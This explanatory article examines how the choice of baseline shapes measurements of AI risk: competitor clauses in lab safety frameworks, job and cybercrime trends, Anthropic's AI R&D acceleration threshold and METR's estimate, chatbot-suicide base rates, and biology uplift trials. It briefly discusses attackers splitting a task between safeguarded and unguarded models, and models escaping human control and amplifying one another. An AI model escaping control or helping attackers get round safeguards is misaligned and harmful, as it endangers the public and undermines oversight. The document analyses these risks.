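The clause may change. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the framework's thresholds to rate Astra as the company's first model with Critical cybersecurity capability. In late September, OpenAI was still working on a framework for its newer practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

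Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025, which Williams and colleagues quote, allows weaker protection against theft for a model that is not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. The company had gone further in February 2025, when it wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September, but still says that some safeguards are much less valuable to society unless the whole industry applies them.

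Meta's 2025 "uniquely enable" test, since replaced, also depended on what competitors' models could do. If a model fell below that threshold, Meta weighed its benefits as well as its risks when deciding how to release it. Williams and colleagues point out that if Meta accepted weaker safeguards because a model was useful, a competitor could then cite Meta's model as a reason to weaken its own safeguards.

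### Why a company might compare itself with its rivals

Suppose 100 people a year look for a chatbot to help them with an attack, and a rival's unguarded model would give each a 2% chance of success. If all 100 already use the rival's model, two attacks succeed in an average year. A second company's strict safeguards would prevent neither attack, but would still cost the company money and turn away some biologists with honest questions. OpenAI has used this reasoning, and so has Anthropic, in its earlier policy. Anthropic wrote that its own contribution to the risk in such a case would be small.

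Anthropic's current argument is about the AI race as a whole. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would determine the pace. The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy, so the pause could leave the world less safe than if that developer had kept going. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

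The argument depends on careful developers making a difference. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that when many actors can build powerful AI, "the 'how' matters enormously". Whether criminals can misuse a model depends on its safeguards, and whether people lose control of it depends partly on how carefully the developer trains it. A company that believes this has a reason to stay at the frontier, but also a reason to keep its safeguards stronger than its rivals'.

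A strict promise can also give a company a reason to deceive itself. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to do so. GovAI adds that if Anthropic had left the promise in place and then used its escape clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. GovAI was at first rather negative about the new policy, but came to think it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain promises it would not keep. It still thinks that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks.

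This is a good argument against an unconditional promise that nobody expects a company to keep, but it doesn't show that any particular reduction in safeguards is harmless. To show that, the company needs evidence about its rivals and their users.

### What a company would have to know

Williams and colleagues divide the judgement behind a competitor clause into three steps. The company must first establish that another model has crossed a danger threshold, which is difficult even for a company's own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards, it had not yet determined whether the model definitely needed them. To judge a competitor's model, a company may have to rely on press releases and published test scores, which can be incomplete or exaggerated.

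The company must then determine that the other model's safeguards are weaker. Competitors keep some safeguards secret, and outsiders can't always detect a safeguard by talking to the model. Different techniques may also work equally well. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring even their own safeguards, and may tend to overrate their own and underrate their competitors'.

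Finally, the company must show that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. Neither OpenAI's "meaningfully" nor the "small" in Anthropic's earlier policy comes with a number. If a company had an 80% chance of getting each of the three steps right, and its errors were independent, it would have about a 51% chance of getting all three right (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

Even a company that knew everything about the other model could be wrong about the attackers. In the example, all 100 attackers knew about the unguarded model and could easily switch to it. Suppose instead that only 60 use it, and that the other 40 try the better-known company's chatbot and fail because of its safeguards. The expected number of successful attacks is then 1.2 a year. If the better-known company drops its safeguards to match, all 100 get help and the figure rises to 2, an increase of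 two thirds. The increase would stay below 10% only if at least 91 of the 100 were already using the unguarded model.

The two models must also be no more dangerous together than separately. Williams and colleagues think this condition is unlikely to hold. They cite *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), in which Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt study attackers who divide a task between models. A capable model with good safeguards can do the difficult parts that look innocent, while a weaker model without safeguards does the openly harmful parts. Comparing only the risk each model poses on its own would miss this.

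The competitor argument applies to accidents only if the harm doesn't grow with the number of users, and it almost certainly does. Suppose a chatbot with weak safeguards gives seriously harmful medical advice to one user in a million each year. A rival with ten million users would harm ten people a year. If a company with 100 million users lowered its safeguards to the same standard, it would harm another 100. Those people were not going to switch to the rival's chatbot, so its existence doesn't justify the added harm. The competitor argument is about determined attackers, who, unlike ordinary users, look for the weakest safeguards.

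Loss of control is different again because there may be no attacker. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, adding a second with an independent 1% chance nearly doubles the risk, as in the earlier calculation with several developers. Williams and colleagues add that escaped models might exchange code or amplify one another's harmful behaviour.

These conditions suggest that a competitor clause should apply, at most, to specific kinds of misuse. For example, if a company showed that nearly all attackers seeking a certain kind of help already get it from an open-weight model, it could relax its safeguard against giving that help and keep the others. OpenAI's clause is partly limited in this way, since it allows changes only "in that capability area", but an area as broad as cybersecurity includes many kinds of attack.

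A series of accurate decisions could still erode standards. One careless company could prompt the others to lower their safeguards suddenly, or many small reductions could add up, as in the ten-release example. Courts may not accept the competitor argument either. Williams and colleagues imagine someone who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause cancer. Each owner could say that its own precautions would not have prevented the disease, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold every owner liable. A company that adopts a safeguard and later weakens it would also struggle to claim that it could not have foreseen the danger.

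### The rule for new trains

European transport regulators compare a new system with existing ones under a principle that French engineers call *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("globally at least as good"), or GAMAB. The new system must be no more dangerous overall than the state of the art, so designers may accept a little more danger in one part of a railway if they remove at least as much from another.

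GAMAB resembles a post-AI baseline because its standard of comparison changes as technology improves, but it allows no increase in risk. In the ten-release example, the first model would already fail because it raises the risk from 1% to 1.1%. If each new system must be at least as safe as the last, small increases cannot build up over a series of releases.

The comparison is also with the best existing practice, whereas a competitor clause lets a company compare itself with a rival that has weaker safeguards. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its precautions because another airline had killed more passengers. They find some similar reasoning in research on viruses, where the added risk of one more laboratory may seem low if several already work with the same virus. But governments regulate these laboratories strictly, unlike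 the careless laboratory in David Krueger's example, so a regulator has had the chance to reject the existing level of risk.

AI developers could not copy the transport rule unchanged, because a new train usually replaces an old one, while a new AI model often joins those already in use. If a railway replaces its trains ten times, and each generation has a 1% yearly chance of a disaster, the risk in any year remains 1%. If ten AI models each have an independent 1% yearly chance of causing a disaster and all remain in use, the combined risk is 9.6% a year, even though each model is at least as safe as the one before it. To work as it does on the railways, the rule would have to apply to the combined risk from all the models in use.

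## Harms measured against a trend or a base rate

Employment, fraud and the pace of research change for many reasons at once, and would have changed even if nobody had built AI. To measure AI's effect on them, an analyst has to estimate how they would have changed without it, because nobody can run a national economy both with and without AI, the way testers can give an old model and a new one the same task in the same week.

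Analysts often use a trend baseline for quantities that change fairly steadily, such as the number of jobs. This baseline is the value expected if an earlier trend had continued. For events that affect a small share of a large population, such as suicides, they use a base rate, which is how often the event happens in a population or period before accounting for the factor under study.

### Start date, shape and comparison group

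Suppose an industry had 100,000 jobs in 2005, 96,000 in 2010 after a recession, 114,000 in 2019 and 117,000 in 2026. Its companies began using AI after 2019. The number of jobs AI seems to have eliminated depends on the baseline.

| Baseline | Expected jobs in 2026 | Actual jobs compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| The 2019 level | 114,000 | 3,000 more |
| A straight line through 2005 and 2019 | 121,000 | 4,000 fewer |
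| A straight line through 2010 and 2019 | 128,000 | 11,000 fewer |
| Constant percentage growth from 2010 to 2019 | 130,300 | 13,300 fewer |
| A similar industry that hardly uses AI and grew by 2% after 2019 | 116,300 | 700 more |

Someone who starts the trend line in 2010 counts the recovery from a recession as normal growth, which nearly triples the apparent loss. The choice between a straight line and constant percentage growth matters more the further ahead one extends the trend, because the gap between them widens.

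The last row uses a second industry as a comparison group instead of the industry's own past. This accounts for shocks that hit both industries after 2019, such as a pandemic or a rise in interest rates, which a trend ending in 2019 would miss. But two industries are seldom alike in everything that matters except AI, as this method requires.

### The missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. The report extended the 2005–2019 growth trend in US white-collar employment to the present, which gave about 33.4 million jobs. The actual number is about 31.9 million, 1.5 million fewer than the trend predicts (Irwin and Brown, *1m+ missing jobs*, 2026).

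White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023. The other 800,000 jobs, more than half of the total, were never created, so no one lost them. They are counted because they would exist if growth had followed its earlier trend.

A third baseline, job growth in the rest of the economy, gives a still larger number. The rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs after April 2023, or roughly 3.6% (total US payrolls were then about 156 million). If white-collar employment had grown at the same rate, it would now be about 33.8 million, which is 1.9 million more than it is.

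According to the report, AI may be to blame, but higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. The hiring boom explains the smaller figure better than the larger one. If companies overhired in 2021 and 2022 and then shed the excess, employment should have fallen back to the old trend, not 1.5 million below it. The boom also inflated employment in April 2023, which makes the fall since then look larger. ChatGPT had been out for only five months by that point, so AI can hardly have caused the first part of the fall.

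Interest rates could explain either figure. The paper stresses that companies are failing to hire new workers rather than laying off existing ones, but a company that stops hiring because borrowing has become expensive looks the same in the statistics as one that stops because AI does the work. The trend line also assumes that the supply of workers keeps growing as it did before 2020, although many baby boomers have since retired.

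More recent figures don't settle the matter. US employers had 214,000 more job openings in October 2026 than in September, as Irwin reports in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (2026). Openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, two fields that seem especially vulnerable to AI. But openings don't always lead to hires, and the hiring rate stayed at 3.4%. The trend depends on the start date here too, since openings were 4.6% of jobs in October, up from 4% in December 2025 but far below the 7.5% of March 2022.

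The missing-jobs report also compares industries. In those where companies use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average. Across the broader economy, the share barely changed. This is better evidence about AI than the 1.5 million figure, because a general slump in hiring should have shown up in both groups. However, the baseline includes the year being tested, which pulls the average towards that year's figure and understates the drop. It also includes the hiring boom, which may overstate the drop.

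Economists often measure a harm against a trend by subtracting one group's change from another's. Suppose the share of new graduates with jobs falls from 80% to 72% in subjects exposed to AI and from 80% to 77% in other subjects. The slump common to both groups accounts for three points of the eight-point fall in the exposed subjects. The other five could be due to AI or to anything else that affected only those subjects.

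*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, groups new graduates by college major. Among those with the most AI-exposed majors, initial employment fell by five percentage points and earnings fell by 13%, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors. Grouping people by major rather than by occupation has the advantage of including graduates who never get a job in an exposed occupation.

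The difference between more and less exposed graduates would overstate the harm from AI if many of the most exposed studied computing, because the technology industry's retreat from its pandemic hiring hit them harder than it hit nurses or teachers. But exposed graduates who move into other sectors compete there with less exposed ones. This makes the comparison group worse off too, so the difference understates the harm.

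Based on the working paper, it is fairly likely that AI has hurt some people at the start of their careers. The paper cannot show how many of the 1.5 million missing jobs are due to AI, because comparing two groups of graduates misses any effect AI had on both, including any jobs it created.

### Cybercrime losses in 2031

People reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, about twice the $10.3 billion of 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel how this total would change under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median experts' forecasts were:

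| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

A journalist could subtract the 2025 total from the $70 billion forecast and write that AI will add $49 billion a year to cybercrime. Another could subtract the slow forecast from the same $70 billion and write that AI will add $24 billion.

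Both baselines include AI use by criminals. They were already using AI in 2025, so the $21 billion includes some AI-assisted fraud, and they also have a capable assistant in the slow scenario. The $24 billion is the effect of rapid rather than slow AI progress, which is useful to a government deciding whether to slow AI down. The $49 billion combines the effect of AI with the effects of everything else that will happen by 2031. Inflation of 2.5% a year would by itself add more than $3 billion to the $21 billion.

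One could also extend the recent trend. Losses rose by about $3.6 billion a year between 2022 and 2025, and another six years at that pace would take them to $42 billion. But they also roughly doubled in those three years, and doubling twice more in the next six would take them to about $87 billion.

| Baseline for 2031 | Losses under the baseline | Rapid-progress forecast minus the baseline |
|---|---|---|
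| The 2025 level | $21 billion | +$49 billion |
| A straight line from 2022 to 2025 | $42 billion | +$28 billion |
| Slow AI progress | $46 billion | +$24 billion |
| Constant percentage growth from 2022 to 2025 | $87 billion | −$17 billion |

The conclusion reverses in the bottom row, where the baseline is a trend of constant percentage growth. Losses of $70 billion would be an improvement on that trend, even in a world with superhuman AI. The panel evidently expects growth to slow, although its experts gave a one-in-four chance of losses of $93 billion or more under rapid progress.

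Starting the trend earlier would make AI look better still. The FBI's total for 2019 was about $3.5 billion, so reported losses almost tripled in the three years before ChatGPT and only doubled in the three years after it. At the earlier growth rate, they would have reached about $30 billion in 2025, $9 billion more than was reported. That gap is not good evidence that AI prevented fraud, because the earlier period included a cryptocurrency boom and a pandemic that moved much of life online, and growth that fast rarely lasts.

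The gap between the two forecasts may not be purely an effect of AI either. The experts answered in May and June 2026, and their forecasts for 2026 already differed by $6 billion, which progress in 2029 could not cause. They may have reasoned that a world heading for rapid progress would already have more capable AI, or richer targets, than one heading for slow progress. All these figures also count reported losses, so the total would rise without any extra crime if the FBI made it easier to file a complaint.

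### Anthropic's test of doubled progress

Anthropic regards a sharp acceleration in AI research as a warning sign because other dangerous capabilities could then develop very quickly. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a threshold that Anthropic's models reach if they become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. They also reach it if Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the normal rate, provided that AI's automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

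In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings a 9-fold improvement because computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient. Doubling the rate means two years of progress in one, which is 9 times 9, or an 81-fold improvement. An 18-fold improvement would be only about 1.3 times the normal rate. If computing power still only tripled, reaching 81-fold would take three normal years of progress in algorithms in a single year, making them 27 times as efficient.

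The baseline has changed twice in 2026. The February version referred to AI progress between 2018 and 2024. In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced that reference with the rate the company would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions" to research. Since July, progress must be double both this expected rate and the fastest rate Anthropic has observed without such contributions over at least three model generations.

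Suppose progress has normally been 9-fold a year, but good ideas are becoming harder to find. Progress would slow to 3-fold a year without AI, but AI's help keeps it at 9-fold.

| Version | Baseline | Has progress doubled? |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 (February) | Progress from 2018 to 2024 | No, it is the same as before |
| 3.1 (April) | The expected rate without AI's help | Yes, since 9 is 3 × 3 |
| 3.4 (July) | Both the expected rate without AI's help and the fastest rate observed without it | No, since it beats only one of them |

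Anthropic made the July change to address cases where AI merely offsets a slowdown. It says there could be a strong argument in such cases that the trend will continue rather than accelerate, and that the threshold is meant to identify the start of dramatic self-improvement. That purpose is reasonable, but the April wording better measured how much difference AI makes, and the July wording is harder to satisfy.

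### METR's estimate

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR published the results as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers.

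METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR mainly relied on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not be surprised if progress had actually sped up by a factor closer to 1.3 or 3.

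The reference period is easy to lose in retelling. Chan and Huamani (2026) wrote in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as "a year ago". But a year before their article was November 2025, when the faster period had already begun.

Other choices move the estimate as well:

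- Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).
- Adding Anthropic's unreleased models raised an earlier estimate of about 1.7 to 1.9, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI).
- Including models from all developers lowers it to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations: the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

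The shape of the earlier trend is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures of progress since 2023 and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. The best fit was two straight lines, and the line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was two to three times steeper. Several other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. Reasoning models arrived during METR's reference period, so that period includes both slower and faster progress. If Anthropic's fastest extended stretch was 25% faster than the period's average, then 1.9 times the average is about 1.5 times the fastest stretch.

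### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic appears to have crossed the threshold already. Progress has roughly doubled, and METR's staff think AI is the main reason it is still so fast.

Cotra's reading is plausible, but it depends on what would have happened without AI. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the reference rate is 1 and the current rate is 2, AI supplied 0.8 of the increase, and progress without it would be running at 1.2. The current rate is about 1.67 times that, which is less than double.

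This calculation assumes that AI contributed nothing during the reference period, but Anthropic's engineers were already using it then. If AI was already raising the rate by a fifth, today's rate without AI would be about 1.03 and the ratio would be 1.94. Outsiders cannot check this assumption, and a modest change to it moves the result from clearly below the threshold to almost exactly on it.

A similar case arose in August, when Anthropic's public Risk Report said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was above two, although it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. In its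 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. With a confidence interval as wide as 1.5 to 2.8, nobody could distinguish 1.97 from 2, so "about two" would have been more informative than "not yet two".

In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

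The policy's wording, "observe or expect", allows this. A warning threshold should probably work this way, because a company that waited for proof of acceleration would have less time to respond. But outsiders can judge an expectation later only if the company says how fast it expects progress to be and by when.

"Twice as fast" is also distinct from other figures for AI's help. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. In one of METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's productivity. According to Cotra, Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times.

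Cotra explains why such a large speed-up might only double overall progress. Progress comes from both computing power and better algorithms, so if computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, it must speed up by the square of the algorithmic improvement, or four to nine times. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's rough estimate is that the work must speed up tenfold. These figures can all be right because each compares a different quantity with its own past.

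### Suicides among chatbot users

When someone dies by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, it is reasonable to ask whether the chatbot contributed. Counting such deaths can't answer that question without a base rate. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If a chatbot has 100 million American users and no effect on their risk of suicide, about 14,000 of them would die by suicide each year at that rate. If half of those people had used the chatbot in their last week, about 7,000 suicides a year would occur within a week of using it, even though it caused none of them.

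The right base rate depends on who the users are. Children rarely die by suicide, so the rate among adults alone is higher, at about 18 per 100,000. If all the users are adults, the expected number rises from 14,000 to 18,000. It also depends on the share of users who are men, because American men die by suicide about four times as often as women.

If the chatbot raised its users' risk by 1%, about 140 more of them would die each year. That would be terrible for one product, but it would be undetectable in the total. A yearly count of 14,000 varies by a couple of hundred in either direction by chance alone, and the choice between the two base rates changes the expected number by 4,000. A comparison with the national rate could detect only a very large effect.

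Figures about users' distress also don't show whether talking to an AI left those users better or worse off. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which was about 1.2 million people a week out of roughly 800 million. This figure indicates how many vulnerable people ChatGPT reaches, and therefore how much good or harm its answers could do.

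Comparing users with non-users of the same age and sex would be an improvement, but people in distress may seek out chatbots. Suppose that severely depressed people have a yearly suicide rate of 100 per 100,000 and everyone else has a rate of 10. If 5% of non-users and 10% of heavy users are severely depressed, the suicide rates are 14.5 per 100,000 for non-users and 19 for heavy users. Heavy users would then die by suicide 31% more often, even if the chatbot had no effect.

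Researchers could instead compare a person's chatbot use in the days before death with their use some months earlier. This controls for differences between people, such as age or a long history of depression, but not for the crisis itself, which may lead someone both to use a chatbot and to die by suicide.

In the most convincing comparison, a company would switch on a new safeguard for a random half of its users and, a year later, for the rest. Independent researchers would match both groups to death records under strict privacy rules. With 50 million people in each half, about 7,000 in each would ordinarily die by suicide in that year, and the researchers would have a good chance of detecting a difference of about 330 deaths, or just under 5%. With one million people in each half, the difference would have to be about a third for them to have the same chance of detecting it.

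Even the larger trial would miss the 1% effect, and it would compare two versions of a chatbot, not using a chatbot with not using one. A finding of no overall difference would not clear the company in a particular case either, because the chatbot could have encouraged some suicides while preventing a similar number of others. The conversations would be the best evidence of how the chatbot affected each person.

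## Measuring the difference with controlled trials

Random assignment, as in the imagined test of a chatbot safeguard, can also measure uplift, which is how much AI improves someone's performance at a task. In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI and compare how many succeed. The group without AI, called the control group, supplies the baseline, so researchers can count its successes instead of extending a trend. Because chance decides who gets AI, talented people are about equally likely to end up in either group, so a large enough gap between the groups is very probably due to AI.

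### Active Site's trial of 153 novices

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on low-risk tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers gave them equipment and goals but no instructions.

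The 76 people in the control group could use the internet but not AI models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The scientists who judged the results did not know who was in which group. Active Site had registered its main measure of success in advance, so it could not pick the most favorable one after seeing the results.

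That measure was completing all three "core" tasks. In the AI group 5.2% did so, against 6.6% of the control group, which is four people against five. The P value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the AI group about 76% of the time. (It doesn't mean there is a 76% chance that AI is useless.)

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives success rates for each task, and readers can work out the number of people from them.

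| Task | With AI | Internet only | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 63 of 77 (82%) | 59 of 76 (78%) | 1.05 |
| Growing cells (core) | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) | 0.85 |
| Producing a virus (core) | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) | 0.79 |

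The best evidence that AI helped comes from the cell-growing task, where the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 51 of 64 succeeded with AI and 40 of 64 without it, a significant difference (P = 0.025). But AI may have affected who kept coming, so random assignment gives this comparison less protection against bias. Hong and colleagues also tested four tasks separately. If AI had no effect on any of them and the results were independent, there would still be a 19% chance of at least one significant result.

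Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 smaller steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. These 21 results are much weaker evidence than 21 separate experiments would be, because nobody can reach a late step of a task without passing the early ones, so a lead at the start tends to persist.

### Which effects the trial could not rule out

"No significant difference" can mean that AI has little effect or that the trial was too small to detect its effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates with AI to without AI runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, the result is compatible with AI lowering that figure to 1.6% or raising it to 17%, but not with a fivefold increase to 33%.

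Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had little statistical power. If AI had truly raised success from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of getting a significant result. For a rise to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%. The result was also sensitive to small changes in the count. If two more members of the AI group had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79.

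Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. The estimated ratio is 1.32 for the core sequence (95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35) and 1.42 for a typical task of this kind (0.74 to 2.62). A 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability if the model's assumptions hold. The observed ratio for the core sequence was below 1, but the model's estimate is above 1 because it also uses data from the tasks at which the AI group did better.

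That seems reasonable, since four successes and five successes carry very little information on their own. But this analysis was not part of the original plan, so it deserves less trust than a registered one. It suggests that the AI of mid-2025 probably helped novices modestly, may have doubled their chances, and is unlikely to have done much more.

### A study at the computer and a pilot at Los Alamos

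AI made a far bigger difference when people only had to answer questions and write code. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tests relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI did better than those without it on seven of the eight sets.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it, an increase of about three and a half times. They also write that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) repeats the phrase, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. It compares the odds of a right answer with and without AI. At 5% accuracy, a novice gives one right answer for every 19 wrong ones. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives 4.16 right answers for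 every 19 wrong ones, or about 18% accuracy.

The design was also weaker than Active Site's. Ten people did the six sets of short questions, alternating between AI and no AI by a fixed rule instead of at random. Comparing people with themselves removes differences in ability, but ten people is a small sample for most of the study. The other 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, each worked either with or without AI on the longer coding and design problems.

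The exception among the eight sets is informative. On a long virology problem, the AI group scored 53% and the control group 58%, a difference well within chance. Zhang and colleagues had given the participants the scientific paper on which the problem was based, and they suspect that this removed AI's advantage. If so, much of AI's help elsewhere may have consisted of finding the right information. (They had also left out part of the instructions by accident, so this result is shakier than the others.)

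Novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four question sets that experts had also tried. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may explain part of the gap. The AI models often did better alone than with a novice. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices using AI scored 25%. When a model can already answer a question, a person can gain a lot just by copying its answer.

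The third study was much smaller. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, to complete a harmless three-day laboratory task. Five had an OpenAI model and the internet, and five had only the internet. The size of AI's advantage depends on what counts as success:

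| What counts as success | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completing all three days at the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Completing them within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Completing them within two attempts, with the intended product confirmed by a final test | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Even the widest gap, three successes against one, is weak evidence. If AI made no difference and four of the ten people were going to succeed anyway, the AI group would still lead by at least that much about one time in four by chance. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which probably raised the control group's success rate.

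Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that such studies should describe how AI helps people instead of testing whether it does. They also recommend tasks that almost nobody in the control group can finish, since AI can't add much to a task that most people manage without it. But in Active Site's trial, so few people in either group finished that a moderate effect would have been hard to detect. Dividing a long task into stages, as both teams recommend, reduces both problems.

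### Why the results differ

Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study and in Active Site's used the same models, OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so better models cannot explain why the AI group did so well in the first study and so poorly in the second.

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary comparing the two studies, gives the usual explanation. Zhang and colleagues tested knowledge and reasoning, where AI is already near or above expert level. Active Site tested physical work, which also requires manual dexterity, familiarity with equipment and other tacit knowledge gained through practice. Both groups of Active Site's participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because it let them watch someone do the work.

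A more recent analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), shows that this explanation is incomplete. It re-examined the AI group's notebooks and chat transcripts for the DNA task. In the original count, 56 people had requested the right materials but only 12 finished, which suggested that 44 people had failed at the bench. However, many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and then used those instead. Only 29 people made a final attempt with materials and a method that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, a rate of 41%, which is about twice the 21% implied by the original count.

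Many novices therefore failed at a step they could have done entirely on a computer, often because AI gave them bad advice. A lack of manual skill would hold novices back no matter how good the models became, but better models can give better advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. The 41% may still overstate the novices' manual skills, since the people who chose correctly may have been the more able ones.

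*From Protocol to Pipette* also points to a case that neither study covers. A novice could design an experiment with AI and have trained staff or robots at a commercial laboratory carry it out. The novice's lack of manual skill would then hardly matter, and the results from tasks done at a computer would be the better guide to how much AI helps.

### What the control group may use

Search engines now show AI-written answers above their ordinary results. Active Site blocked these answers for its control group, and Zhang and colleagues told theirs to use Google's plain "Web" tab, so both groups searched the web in a way most people no longer do. This is close to a pre-AI baseline, which is suitable for measuring how much AI helps attackers in total. If the control groups had seen the AI answers, the trials would have measured how much a chatbot adds to a search engine that already contains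 AI, and the uplift would probably have been smaller.

A trial could also supply a post-AI baseline by giving a third group the previous year's best models. But Active Site's trial was already too small with two groups, and dividing its 153 participants among three would leave 51 in each.

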